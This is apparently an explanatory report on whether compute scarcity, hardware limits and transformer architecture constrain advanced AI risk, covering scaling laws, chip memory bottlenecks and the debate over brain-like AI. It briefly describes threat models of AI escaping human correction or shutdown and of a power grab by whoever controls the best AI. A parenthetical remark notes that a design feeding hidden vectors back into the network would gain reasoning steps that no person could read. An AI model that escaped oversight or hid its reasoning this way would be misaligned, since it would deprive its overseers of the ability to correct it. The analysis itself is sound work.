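# Whether compute and architectural limits constrain advanced AI risk

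## How compute and architecture could limit AI risk

Compute is the processing that computer chips do when a developer builds or runs an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Today's leading systems need enormous amounts of it, and therefore need specialised chips, electricity and the money for both. Most of these systems also share one basic design. Some researchers infer that the most dangerous kinds of AI will arrive late, be limited to a few developers, or never arrive, because chips are scarce, physics limits how much chips can improve, or a better design is hard to find. Critics reply that developers keep finding ways to get the same results with less compute, and that other developers soon learn these methods.

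In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published for the evaluator METR in November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that public models are quickly getting better at AI research work and that the gains are becoming harder to measure. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of the research institute's findings, includes a test from the same month in which six models tried real tasks from the institute's work. None met its standard for an employee, not even Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on its capabilities index.

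### Where the compute goes

Developers measure compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on decimal numbers like 3.14. The largest training runs have probably used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific survey prepared with help from more than 100 experts.

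A neural network consists of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Training gives the network many examples and adjusts those strengths slightly whenever its output is wrong. The final strengths, called weights or parameters, make up the model. Training compute is the total FLOP used in this process. For a leading model, the main phase of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, and a shorter refinement phase, called post-training, follows.

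Inference is the use of a finished model, and inference compute is the FLOP this requires. The amount available determines how many copies of a model a developer can run at once and how long each can work on a problem. Working time has become more important with reasoning systems, which write out intermediate steps before they answer and so use much more compute on each question. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. In 2025, the company split that capacity roughly evenly between inference and research and development.

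Developers also spend compute on trying out ideas before and between their main training runs. This experiment compute is easy to overlook, because public discussion of what a model cost usually means the final run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the runs behind OpenAI's released models took only 9.6% of the $5 billion it spent on research compute in 2024. For MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public, the shares came to 22.6% and 12.3%. Experiments accounted for much of the rest, along with generating artificial training data and training models that never came out. (These are shares of money. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so a count in FLOP would look less lopsided.)

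A company that already knows which ideas worked could in principle skip much of the compute spent finding them. MiniMax's higher share is consistent with this but Z.ai's is not, and Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to settle the question. The possibility still matters because the compute needed to discover a method may be a poor guide to the compute others need to use it.

### Architecture and scale

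A neural network's architecture is the set of operations it applies to its input and the order in which it applies them. Most leading models use the transformer, an architecture in which a step called attention passes information between positions in a text. In the sentence "The trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too big", attention lets the network's representation of "it" take in information from "trophy".

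More training compute can make a model more capable because it allows a larger network, more training examples, or both, and a larger network trained on more text can learn rarer and subtler patterns. How much this helps has to be measured empirically, and the gains have been surprisingly regular. Bengio and colleagues write that, over six orders of magnitude in model size, each tenfold increase in training compute has tended to improve performance by a predictable amount. Researchers call these regularities scaling laws. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with roughly 10,000 times as much raw compute as GPT-2, which came out about four years earlier. GPT-2 wrote grammatical text that meant almost nothing, while GPT-4 could answer sophisticated questions about law, science and programming. Better methods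 also account for some of that improvement.

Scaling laws summarise what researchers have observed so far and are not guaranteed to keep holding. They predict technical measures of performance, not usefulness. Funding for larger models may also run out before the scaling trend ends. For example, OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though the model had improved about as much as the laws predicted.

### Software progress and effective compute

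Software progress is the fall over time in the training compute that a developer needs for a given capability, through better algorithms or better data. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), explains it with a graph of capability against training compute. A new method shifts the whole line to the left, so that the same capability now costs less. The size of the shift is the efficiency gain, and it leads to a definition that much of the later argument uses:

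effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

Effective compute is measured relative to a chosen starting date. If this year's methods need a quarter of the compute that last year's needed for the same result, the efficiency gain since last year is 4. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP with this year's methods therefore has an effective compute of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and should do as well as a run four times its size with last year's methods.

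The definition assumes that a method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, which is false for some important methods. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, also fits the definition poorly. With little compute, it can bring a small model to a level that a larger model has already reached, but as Ho points out, it does not let the developer with the largest training run go any higher.

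The formula shows how long a compute advantage lasts. A lab with a tenth of the leader's training compute needs a 10-fold efficiency gain to reach the leader's present level, and the wait in years is log 10 divided by the log of the yearly gain. If efficiency improves 3 times a year, the wait is about two years, since two years give a 9-fold gain. If it improves 10 times a year, the wait is one year. Ho's best guess is 10 times a year, with a range from 2 to 50, which would put the wait between three years and four months and about seven months.

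The small lab, though, only reaches the level where the leader stands now. According to Bengio and colleagues, the training compute of the largest models has been growing about fivefold a year. If the leader keeps that up while the small lab's chips stay the same, then after one year at the faster rate of software progress, the leader has 50 times its old effective compute and the small lab has just matched the old figure. The gap between them has grown from tenfold to fiftyfold.

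### Ceiling, pace and access

The claim that compute will limit AI can mean that it will cap how capable AI ever becomes, slow its progress, or reduce the number of people who can build it. People on both sides of the debate conflate these meanings. Each limit would constrain a different kind of risk, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

The claim of a ceiling bears most directly on systems beyond human control, meaning AI that pursues its own goals and that people can no longer correct or shut down. A ceiling prevents this only if it lies below the level of capability a system needs to escape control, and nobody knows where that level is. Bengio and colleagues include four scenarios for 2030 that the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, developed with them. In one, which roughly describes a ceiling, existing methods hit fundamental limits and progress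 flattens, as the speed of passenger aircraft did after 1960. They judge this scenario plausible, along with another in which AI matches or surpasses people across cognitive work by 2030.

Effective compute is the amount of physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so a cap on chips would put a ceiling on capability only if software progress also ran out. The argument for a ceiling from architecture instead assumes that transformers have limits no amount of scale will remove and that nobody will find a design without them.

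Limiting the pace of change matters because change can come too fast to manage even if every AI system does what its owners want. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue this by imagining the events of the century after 1925 happening ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. In an AI boom, technology would speed up, but human deliberation and institutional schedules mostly would not.

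MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that training compute grows by a factor of about 4.5 a year and efficiency by a factor of about 3, which together multiply effective compute by 13 or 14 each year. At that rate, a thousandfold increase takes about 2.7 years. If training runs stopped growing and software progress continued at the same pace, it would take 6.3 years. That would give regulators much more time, but it wouldn't protect against whatever a thousandfold increase brings. A chip shortage might also slow software progress, because new ideas need experiment compute to test them and some pay off only in very large training runs. There is little sign of a slowdown yet. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR assessed progress at Anthropic in November 2026 and found capabilities advancing at roughly twice their rate between March 2024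 and October 2025.

The claim about access concerns misuse by many actors, including criminals, terrorists and reckless governments, who might use AI for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. The barrier to access appears high. Bengio and colleagues estimate that a leading training run costs around $500 million in compute alone. Chip supply also differs between countries. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own chips, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

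However, most people who want a capability don't need to train a model for it. They can pay to use one, steal one, or download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run. Open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed models, according to *International AI Safety Report: Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025). Someone who downloads a model is limited only by the compute needed to run it.

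Scarce, expensive chips may limit the training of leading models to a few companies. That would keep the newest capabilities from outsiders for a while, but it would not stop those companies from building a system they cannot control. Scarcity may even add to a danger that MacAskill and Moorhouse list separately, that whoever controls the most advanced AI uses it to take power over everyone else.

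### The access effect and the performance effect

A single efficiency gain lets more actors reach a given level of capability and also lets the leaders go further. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) named these the access effect and the performance effect when discussing methods that need less training data. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) applied both to compute, which is the version relevant here.

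In the model, an investment *i* buys *f*ₕ(*i*) operations, depending on the price of hardware. Those operations yield a performance *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)), which depends on the algorithms. Both functions improve over time. "Compute efficiency" here therefore includes cheaper chips as well as software progress. Together, these improvements cut the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of pictures, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

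Pilz and colleagues illustrate the two effects with a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, none of whom can at first build a model with some "Capability X". As efficiency improves, the large investor becomes able to build one, then the company, and finally the individual. By then the large investor's models are well beyond X. Dangerous capabilities should likewise appear first at the developers with the most compute and then spread to others. The delay gives governments and developers time to prepare, and the leading developers can use their better models for defence, for instance to find and repair software flaws before others can exploit them with weaker models. Pilz and colleagues worry more about biology, because a better model may not find a cure for a pathogen that a somewhat worse one helped to make.

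In the simple version of the model, spending stays constant and everyone gets each improvement at the same time. In practice, the leaders increase their spending faster than others and publish less than they used to, which widens the gap. Releasing an AI model's parameters closes the gap at once for that model. Danger also does not always start with the biggest spenders. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, and Pilz and colleagues warn that similar biological tools could help someone design a weapon.

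The access effect can also increase the risk of losing control of AI, not just the risk of misuse. If a leading developer finds that a certain kind of model is uncontrollable and declines to deploy it, efficiency gains will eventually let others build the same kind of model, and one of them may be less careful.

A ceiling on performance would also have drawbacks. Once the leading developers reach it, further efficiency gains do little for them, while their followers keep catching up. This happened with handwritten digit recognition, where programs passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s and had almost no room left to improve. A ceiling low enough to rule out uncontrollable systems would eventually give everyone access to systems as capable as the best available. Defenders would no longer have better models than attackers, and would have to rely on having enough inference compute to run more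 copies.

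## Tim Dettmers's argument that hardware will stop improving too soon

Tim Dettmers is an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University and a research scientist at the Allen Institute for AI. In December 2025 he published *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, an essay against the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do anything a person can. He starts from "the physical reality of computation", which he thinks most forecasts leave out. He traces the omission to Oxford-style philosophy and the rationality culture of the San Francisco Bay Area, where people discuss scaling as if it were a thought experiment, in a passage that Appel (2025) reproduced in *Quoting Tim Dettmers*.

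The argument goes like this:

1. Computation is physical. A chip can only add or multiply numbers that have reached its arithmetic units, and bringing them there from memory takes time and energy.
2. Moving data now costs more than doing arithmetic on it. Smaller transistors made arithmetic much cheaper but did less for memory and wiring.
3. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, reached their best performance for the money around 2018. Later gains were mostly one-offs, such as less precise number formats, and a designer can use each of those only once.
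4. Equal steps in capability need multiplying amounts of compute. Better chips used to supply much of the increase. Without them, developers have to buy it all with more money and more power, which leaves one year of scaling, perhaps two.

This is an argument for a ceiling, and it comes with a date. Scaling should run out between December 2026 and December 2027.

The claim that GPUs peaked in 2018 is about half right. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) found that recent gains in Nvidia's chips have generally come with higher energy use and higher prices, unlike the gains in ordinary processors in the late twentieth century. But Nvidia's H100 still offers roughly 1.5 times as much computing per dollar as the previous generation, the A100, and both chips came out after 2018. In Epoch AI's chip-sales data, an H100 does the work of about 3.2 A100s. It costs about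 twice as much ($25,000 against $12,000) and draws 1.75 times the power. Memory speed per dollar fell, because by Nvidia's specifications the speed rose only from about 2 trillion bytes a second to 3.35 trillion.

### The memory bottleneck

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to move the model's weights from memory to its arithmetic units. Whether memory or arithmetic limits the speed depends on how many operations the chip performs on each byte it reads.

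Nvidia's headline figure for the H100 is 1,979 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. That assumes specially arranged matrices in which the chip can skip half the entries because they are zero. For ordinary matrices the figure is half as large, about 989 trillion. The memory delivers 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so to stay busy the chip needs

989 trillion operations per second ÷ 3.35 trillion bytes per second ≈ 295 operations per byte

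A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes. When the model generates text for a single user, the chip uses each weight for one multiplication and one addition before moving on to the next. That is one operation per byte, and the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

Suppose a model has 30 billion weights, which fill 60 of the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. For each token, reading the weights takes about 18 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes about 0.06, so the model can write at most 56 tokens a second. A chip that did arithmetic ten times faster but had the same memory would not write tokens any faster.

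One way engineers get around this is to store each weight in fewer bits. *LLM inference speed of light* (2024) gives the example of a consumer card, Nvidia's RTX 4090, which needs 14.1 milliseconds to read 14.2 gigabytes of 16-bit weights. Using 8-bit weights halves the amount of data and cuts the time to 7.0 milliseconds.

Another is to serve many users at once. The chip then reads each weight once and applies it to everyone's text, so 295 users would give the H100 its 295 operations per byte. But the model also stores intermediate results for each conversation in a key-value cache, and one user's cache can't be used to process another user's text.

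Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated when arithmetic, rather than reading from memory, would limit a rack of 72 newer Nvidia chips running Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion weights. Reading the weights takes 0.87 milliseconds per token, however many users there are, and reading each user's cache adds about 0.0005 milliseconds. The rack can use its spare arithmetic capacity to process new prompts while it writes answers to earlier ones. Arithmetic becomes the limit at about 870 simultaneous users with prompts of 8,000 tokens, and at about 130 with prompts of 25,000 tokens.

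So the memory bottleneck is far worse for someone running a model alone than for a popular service. It also matters less in training, where a developer processes thousands of tokens together and uses each piece of data fetched from memory in many calculations.

### Dan Fu's reply

Dan Fu replied to Dettmers within days. Fu teaches at the University of California, San Diego, and leads work on kernels, the low-level programs that run on AI chips, at the cloud company Together AI. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument. He says that training runs such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-4 often use only about 20% of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and that inference often uses less than 10%. Better software and training with 4-bit numbers could, he argues, recover much of the unused capacity. Fu also pointed out that the models of late 2025 were trained on older chips and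 did not yet reflect clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest ones.

Raising utilization from 20% to 100% would provide only about one year's growth in training compute. Perfect software, which nobody has, would get five times as much computation out of the same chips, and the training compute of the largest models has been growing about fivefold a year.

Inference has more room to improve in theory, but Dettmers's account predicts that some arithmetic capacity will sit idle. A chip that is waiting for memory can use more of its arithmetic only by doing more calculations with each byte it moves. Software can do some of this. Epoch AI fitted its calculations to 111 real runs on Nvidia chips and estimated that they reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed but only 30% of their rated memory speed, partly because the chips also spend time exchanging data. Speculative decoding, in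 which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass, helps too. It roughly triples the speed of writing and raises total output by 1.6 to 2 times.

Dettmers and Fu resumed their dispute in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?*, where Dettmers stressed memory movement and Fu stressed the performance that developers leave unused. Much of their dispute depends on how many more gains like these engineers will find. Dettmers may be right that each gain can be made only once, but engineers could keep finding new ones for years.

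### How far away the physical limits are

Physics sets a final limit, but it is probably a long way off. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which the research group calls a rough note, estimates how much effective compute could still grow through better chips, more chips and better software.

The estimate for chips is based on Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. One joule can erase at most 3 × 10²⁰ bits. An operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and puts out 8, so it erases at least 8, which Forethought rounds up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. That gives a limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Chips now perform about 10¹³ operations per joule, so their efficiency could improve by a factor of about 3 million. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might allow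 improvement beyond this limit.

This calculation covers the energy used to erase bits but leaves out the energy used to move them, which is what Dettmers worries about. Forethought's estimate, based on one from Epoch AI, may be more relevant: the current kind of chip has room to improve by a factor of about 200. If developers could turn all of that improvement into larger training runs, it would cover a little over three years of growth at the recent rate of fivefold a year.

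More chips could add a factor of about 300,000 using energy captured on Earth. Forethought assumes that AI's share of the world's electricity could rise 100-fold, from 0.1–0.3%, and that solar power could increase total energy capture 3,000-fold. Software might add a factor of about 10¹², an estimate that starts from how little computing a human brain needs to learn. These estimates don't cover how quickly these gains could be achieved, so Dettmers could be wrong about the ceiling and still be right that progress is about to slow.

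### The argument from computational complexity

Another argument for a ceiling comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how fast the work of solving a problem grows as the problem gets bigger. Sorting a list twice as long takes only a little more than twice the work. For the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, the work of finding an exact answer can grow exponentially in the worst case.

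The writer Ramez Naam argued that AI can't improve itself explosively because designing intelligence gets disproportionately harder as the target intelligence rises. Suppose the difficulty grows with the square of the target intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a system only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team. That is 70% of the AI's own level, so self-improvement would stop.

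In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern lists the premises such an argument needs. Most important tasks must be computationally hard. Those tasks must be solvable only at small sizes, so that the best agent can solve only slightly larger instances than everyone else. Solving slightly larger instances must bring only slightly more reward, and small advantages must stay small over time. Gwern thinks each premise is questionable or false.

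The theorems mostly concern exact answers in the worst case, and people rarely need those. Researchers have found exact solutions to travelling salesman problems with up to 85,900 cities. For a problem with 1,904,711 cities, they found a route at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. Chess and Go are also computationally hard, and computers beat people at both. Human brains presumably face the same mathematical limits as machines, so the limits alone can't show that machines will stop improving near the human level.

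Gwern also objects that Naam's complexity argument assumes fixed resources, when an AI could use more computers. That assumption would be much more reasonable if chips stopped improving, as Dettmers argues they will, and developers could not afford more of them. Gwern's reply shows that complexity theory gives little reason to rule out fast self-improvement, but not that self-improvement would be fast.

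Researchers can still find ways to do even basic arithmetic in fewer operations. Most of a neural network's computation is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The ordinary method takes about n³ operations for two n-by-n matrices, and decades of research had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. In November 2026, as Andreas Maier reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4. The company had published the faster method in October, and outside researchers have since independently proved that it works. The proof also rules out any lower exponent, including the 2 that many researchers had expected.

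A lower exponent does not by itself reduce the work at the matrix sizes AI uses, because the exponent describes how the work grows for very large matrices and leaves out the constant factor. For matrices 16,384 entries wide, n³ is about 1,450 times n^2.25, so a constant factor 1,450 times that of the ordinary method would cancel the whole saving. Gwern notes that a simple algorithm with a worse growth rate often beats a sophisticated one in practice. A faster method also doesn't help a model generating text for one user, because that task multiplies a matrix by a single column of numbers, and the chip still has to read every weight.

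### The forecast after one year

At the start of 2026, the world's AI chips had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s and needed over 10 gigawatts of electricity, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that total computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

The computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

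Dettmers could accept all of this, because he expected progress to require exponentially more resources, and developers have been spending exponentially more. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, and that its spending is growing about fourfold a year. Whether the hardware itself improved is a harder test of his argument.

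Hardware has kept improving. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their combined computing power doubled because the chips were more powerful. Capacity for running AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If data movement were holding back each new generation of hardware more than the last, agent capacity should have grown more slowly than raw computing capacity. Epoch AI found in May that the world's total memory speed was growing 4.1-fold a year, against 3.4-fold for arithmetic.

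The leading developers could also get more compute without any new chips being made. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's data centres held the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, or only about a tenth of the world total. Most of the rest probably goes to uses other than frontier AI, and a developer willing to pay enough could buy some of it.

Plans for the largest sites are better evidence for a slowdown. Cottier (2026), in *The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled*, found that the record had doubled every seven months since August 2024, from the equivalent of 80,000 H100s to 760,000 in May 2026. SpaceX's Colossus 2 was due to reach 1.1 million in July, but the projections show nothing larger until October 2027, when a Google site should reach 2 million. At the earlier pace, the record would have more than quadrupled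 over those 15 months. Two other sites would then pass 3 million within about three months, so the slowdown may be temporary.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* had predicted a similar slowdown, because larger projects take longer to build. It predicted that labs would keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for only another one or two years, by giving training a larger share of their chips. That timetable is close to Dettmers's, but longer construction times would delay growth rather than end it. *Slowdown After 2028* predicts a later slowdown, when funding stops growing so quickly.

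The one-year version of Dettmers's forecast was wrong. The two-year version could still come true, but only if developers abandon many sites already under construction.

### Memory, packaging, power and finance

Compute consists of several products from different suppliers, and a shortage of any one can hold up the rest. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined chip packaging, high-bandwidth memory and electric power as separate limits. It still concluded that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. That is about 2,000 times 10²⁶ FLOP, which the largest runs have probably passed.

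High-bandwidth memory is made of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor so that data travels a shorter distance. Demand for it can grow faster than demand for processors. Nvidia's GB300 rack, for example, has 20.7 terabytes of it, while the otherwise similar GB200 rack has 13.4. The extra memory holds more users' caches, but both racks read memory at the same speed.

Packaging is the step that joins the processor and the memory stacks on a shared base with very dense wiring. It needs its own factories, so a manufacturer with plenty of processors and memory can still be short of finished AI chips if there is too little packaging capacity.

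By July 2026, AI was drawing tens of gigawatts of electricity worldwide, comparable to New York State's use, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Part of the difficulty in supplying this power is that developers need it at particular sites, where grid connections and permits can take years to arrange. Anthropic has dealt with this by leasing capacity at five sites from several builders at once, with a combined 1.43 gigawatts for computing equipment.

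There is more disagreement about whether money is a limit. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) looked at how Anthropic paid for its expansion. In November 2025 the company had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue and announced a $50 billion programme. Investors have since provided or committed nearly $50 billion in loans. Broadcom, which profits when Anthropic uses more of its chips, guaranteed most of the money for them. Lenders provided another $4.5 billion without the guarantee, but at 8.5% interest instead of 5.75%, partly because they would also be repaid last. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit.

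The Information reported the opposite view, that capital is now a tighter limit than compute. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. Meeting the demand that McKinsey projects for 2030 could cost nearly $7 trillion. Even the largest technology companies are running short of spare cash. In June, Epoch AI expected the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. The Anthropic deals show that lenders will finance the current stage of growth. They are weaker evidence that lenders would finance a stage ten times larger, especially since the suppliers providing the guarantees also depend on continued AI growth.

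### Slower progress or higher prices

Customers felt the shortage in the first half of 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's servers could not keep up with demand and that paying customers were running into usage limits and outages. Anthropic made sessions count faster against those limits at peak hours. OpenAI began closing Sora, its video generator, while the number of developers using its coding assistant Codex reached four million a week, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*

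In May, Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's newest chips, about 40% of world capacity, could produce 20 billion tokens a second from a model like Kimi K2.6 if prompts were short, but only 500 million with prompts of 128,000 tokens, which long coding tasks can easily reach. It compared this with estimates of demand, which ranged from 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second. So there was enough capacity for ordinary chat but perhaps not for coding agents. Demand was growing about tenfold a year, while supply grew 3.4-fold. The demand figures are rough, since nobody outside the companies knows how many of those tokens came from large models.

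Epoch AI expected the price of output from the largest models to rise as a result. Evans, in *Ways to think about token pricing*, thinks the shortage is temporary, because it came from a sudden rise in demand for one use, software development, and a trillion dollars or more of new data centres is on the way. The 4.6-fold growth in capacity for agents supports his point about supply, but it is less than half the growth rate that Epoch AI estimated for demand.

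There is little sign that the chip shortage slowed progress in AI capabilities. METR assessed that progress at Anthropic sped up. It might have been faster with more chips, since experiments and customers compete for the same hardware, though no one can test this. But a company short of chips can ration its customers or close a product before it cuts research, and both Anthropic and OpenAI cut back on what they offered customers.

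Scarcity has therefore mostly limited access to the newest models. In the spring of 2026, Kimi K2.6 performed about as well as GPT-5 had the previous August, and its output cost less than a seventh as much as output from GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's leading model. Customising a model can also take little compute. Dettmers and four colleagues at the Allen Institute, who began work on coding agents with 32 GPUs, developed a method for adapting a model of 32 billion weights to a user's own data in a couple of GPU-days.

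## Steven Byrnes's argument that brain-like AI would need little compute

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, thinks AI needs so many chips only because developers are using the wrong learning algorithm. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that someone will find a much better one, which would lead to superintelligence on very little hardware. By superintelligence he means AI that figures things out far better and faster than people in nearly every field. He says this will probably take 5 to 25 years, though nobody really knows.

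Byrnes begins by arguing that language models have a ceiling. In the main phase of training, a model learns to predict each next token in an enormous amount of human writing, and Byrnes thinks nearly all of its power comes from this imitation. Imitation works quickly because people have already made the discoveries that the model picks up, but he doesn't see how it can go much beyond what people know. Children, by contrast, can create a grammatical language without one to copy, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language. His practical test is whether an AI can found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. Groups of people have done this, but no AI can, and Byrnes expects that language models never will, whatever developers add to them.

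Byrnes cites the human brain as evidence that something better exists. He thinks human intelligence comes mostly from the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which he describes as about 100 million repeating units that all run more or less the same learning algorithm. The design has to be simple enough to fit in a rather small genome, but it enabled people to invent farming, computers and rockets. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about how the cortex works, but none has led to a simulation with practical uses. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that no one has yet discovered.

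Byrnes then guesses that one consumer gaming GPU would be enough to run a human-level AI at human speed, and even to train it from scratch. He estimates that training would take a thousandth of the compute used to train language models in 2022. OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, mostly in that year, so his estimate comes to about 2 × 10²² FLOP. In practice he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s for a couple of weeks. That is roughly consistent, since ten H100s at full rated speed would take about 23 days. But Byrnes says the estimate rests largely on his opinions about which computations the brain performs, and he doesn't defend it in the essay.

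### Why chip controls would fail

If Byrnes is right, the only real barrier to superintelligence is that nobody knows the algorithm, since anyone who can rent ten H100s already has the hardware. He estimates that tens of thousands of actors around the world could train a superintelligence once the algorithm was known. He thinks it would help only slightly if governments knew where every giant data centre was and what code it ran, because the training could happen anywhere.

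Byrnes thinks progress toward the algorithm will come from people who experiment with small models and publish their papers and code, and he considers government control of this research too unlikely to be worth discussing. He also worries that campaigns against large language models help these researchers, who can present their own work as the safer alternative.

Byrnes expects little time to react once the new kind of AI does anything impressive. He thinks reaching superintelligence from there will take 0 to 30 person-years of further research, and two years at most. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario built around language models, the same progress takes millions of person-years of research. The only way Byrnes sees to slow down is for a single group to keep the algorithm secret, get far ahead and spend its lead on testing, which he thinks might gain months.

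All of this depends on the claims that there is a limit to what language models can do and that their successor will need little compute. People can at least partly test both claims now.

### What a transformer can do in one pass

The best mathematical argument for a ceiling concerns how many steps a transformer can take in a row. It has a fixed number of layers. During a pass, each layer works on every position in the text at once and sends its results up to the next layer, never back down. The network can therefore do a vast amount of work in parallel, but only a limited number of steps that each depend on the one before.

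Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculated this limit for Gemma 3, a family of Google models. They counted the longest chain of simple operations between the input and the next token, where a simple operation combines at most two numbers. One multiplication is one step. Adding up four numbers takes two steps, because the network can add both pairs at once and then add the two sums, and in general adding *n* numbers takes log₂ *n* steps. For the Gemma 3 model with 27 billion weights, a text of *T* tokens allows at most

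11,322 + 20 × log₂ *T*

steps in a row. At the greatest length the model accepts, that comes to 11,662. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps.

Some problems need longer chains of thought as they get bigger. Suppose a model gets a list of flights and has to work out whether a traveller can get from one airport to another with any number of changes. *Let Me Think!* (2025) uses the abstract version of this problem, which is to determine whether a path connects two points in a network. Transformers that answer in one pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which are those that circuits can solve when their depth stays fixed and their size grows only moderately. As *Let Me Think!* explains, computer scientists commonly conjecture, but have not proved, that no such circuits can solve the connection problem for networks of every size.

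A wider network would hardly help. According to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), the width would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the text, which is impractical. Adding a few layers as the text gets longer helps much more. If the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the text's length, a transformer can solve the connection problem even when the links run in only one direction.

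A transformer can get around the limit without more layers by writing out intermediate steps. Each token it writes becomes input to the next pass through the network, so a thousand tokens of reasoning allow a chain up to a thousand times longer, or nearly 12 million steps for the largest Gemma 3 model. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), a survey of this research, includes a 2024 proof by Li and colleagues that a transformer of fixed depth can use *T* written steps to simulate any circuit of size *T*. But if the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size, the model stays within TC⁰. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that a transformer with no limit on the length of its reasoning can in theory simulate any computer program. Real models fall short of that because they can hold only a limited amount of text and store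 numbers with limited precision.

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment that tested a model with 6 billion weights on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model's accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2% when researchers trained it to answer without intermediate steps.

So fixed depth limits a single pass, and a developer can buy more passes with inference compute. At 56 tokens a second, the H100's limit in the earlier example, a thousand tokens of reasoning take about 18 seconds. (A design that fed hidden vectors back into the network in place of words would gain the extra steps without writing anything a person could read.)

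### Apple's puzzle experiments

The theorems show that some transformer with the right weights could carry out a long calculation, but they don't show that training will find those weights. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published evidence in *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025) that training had not found them. The researchers tested reasoning models on four puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time.

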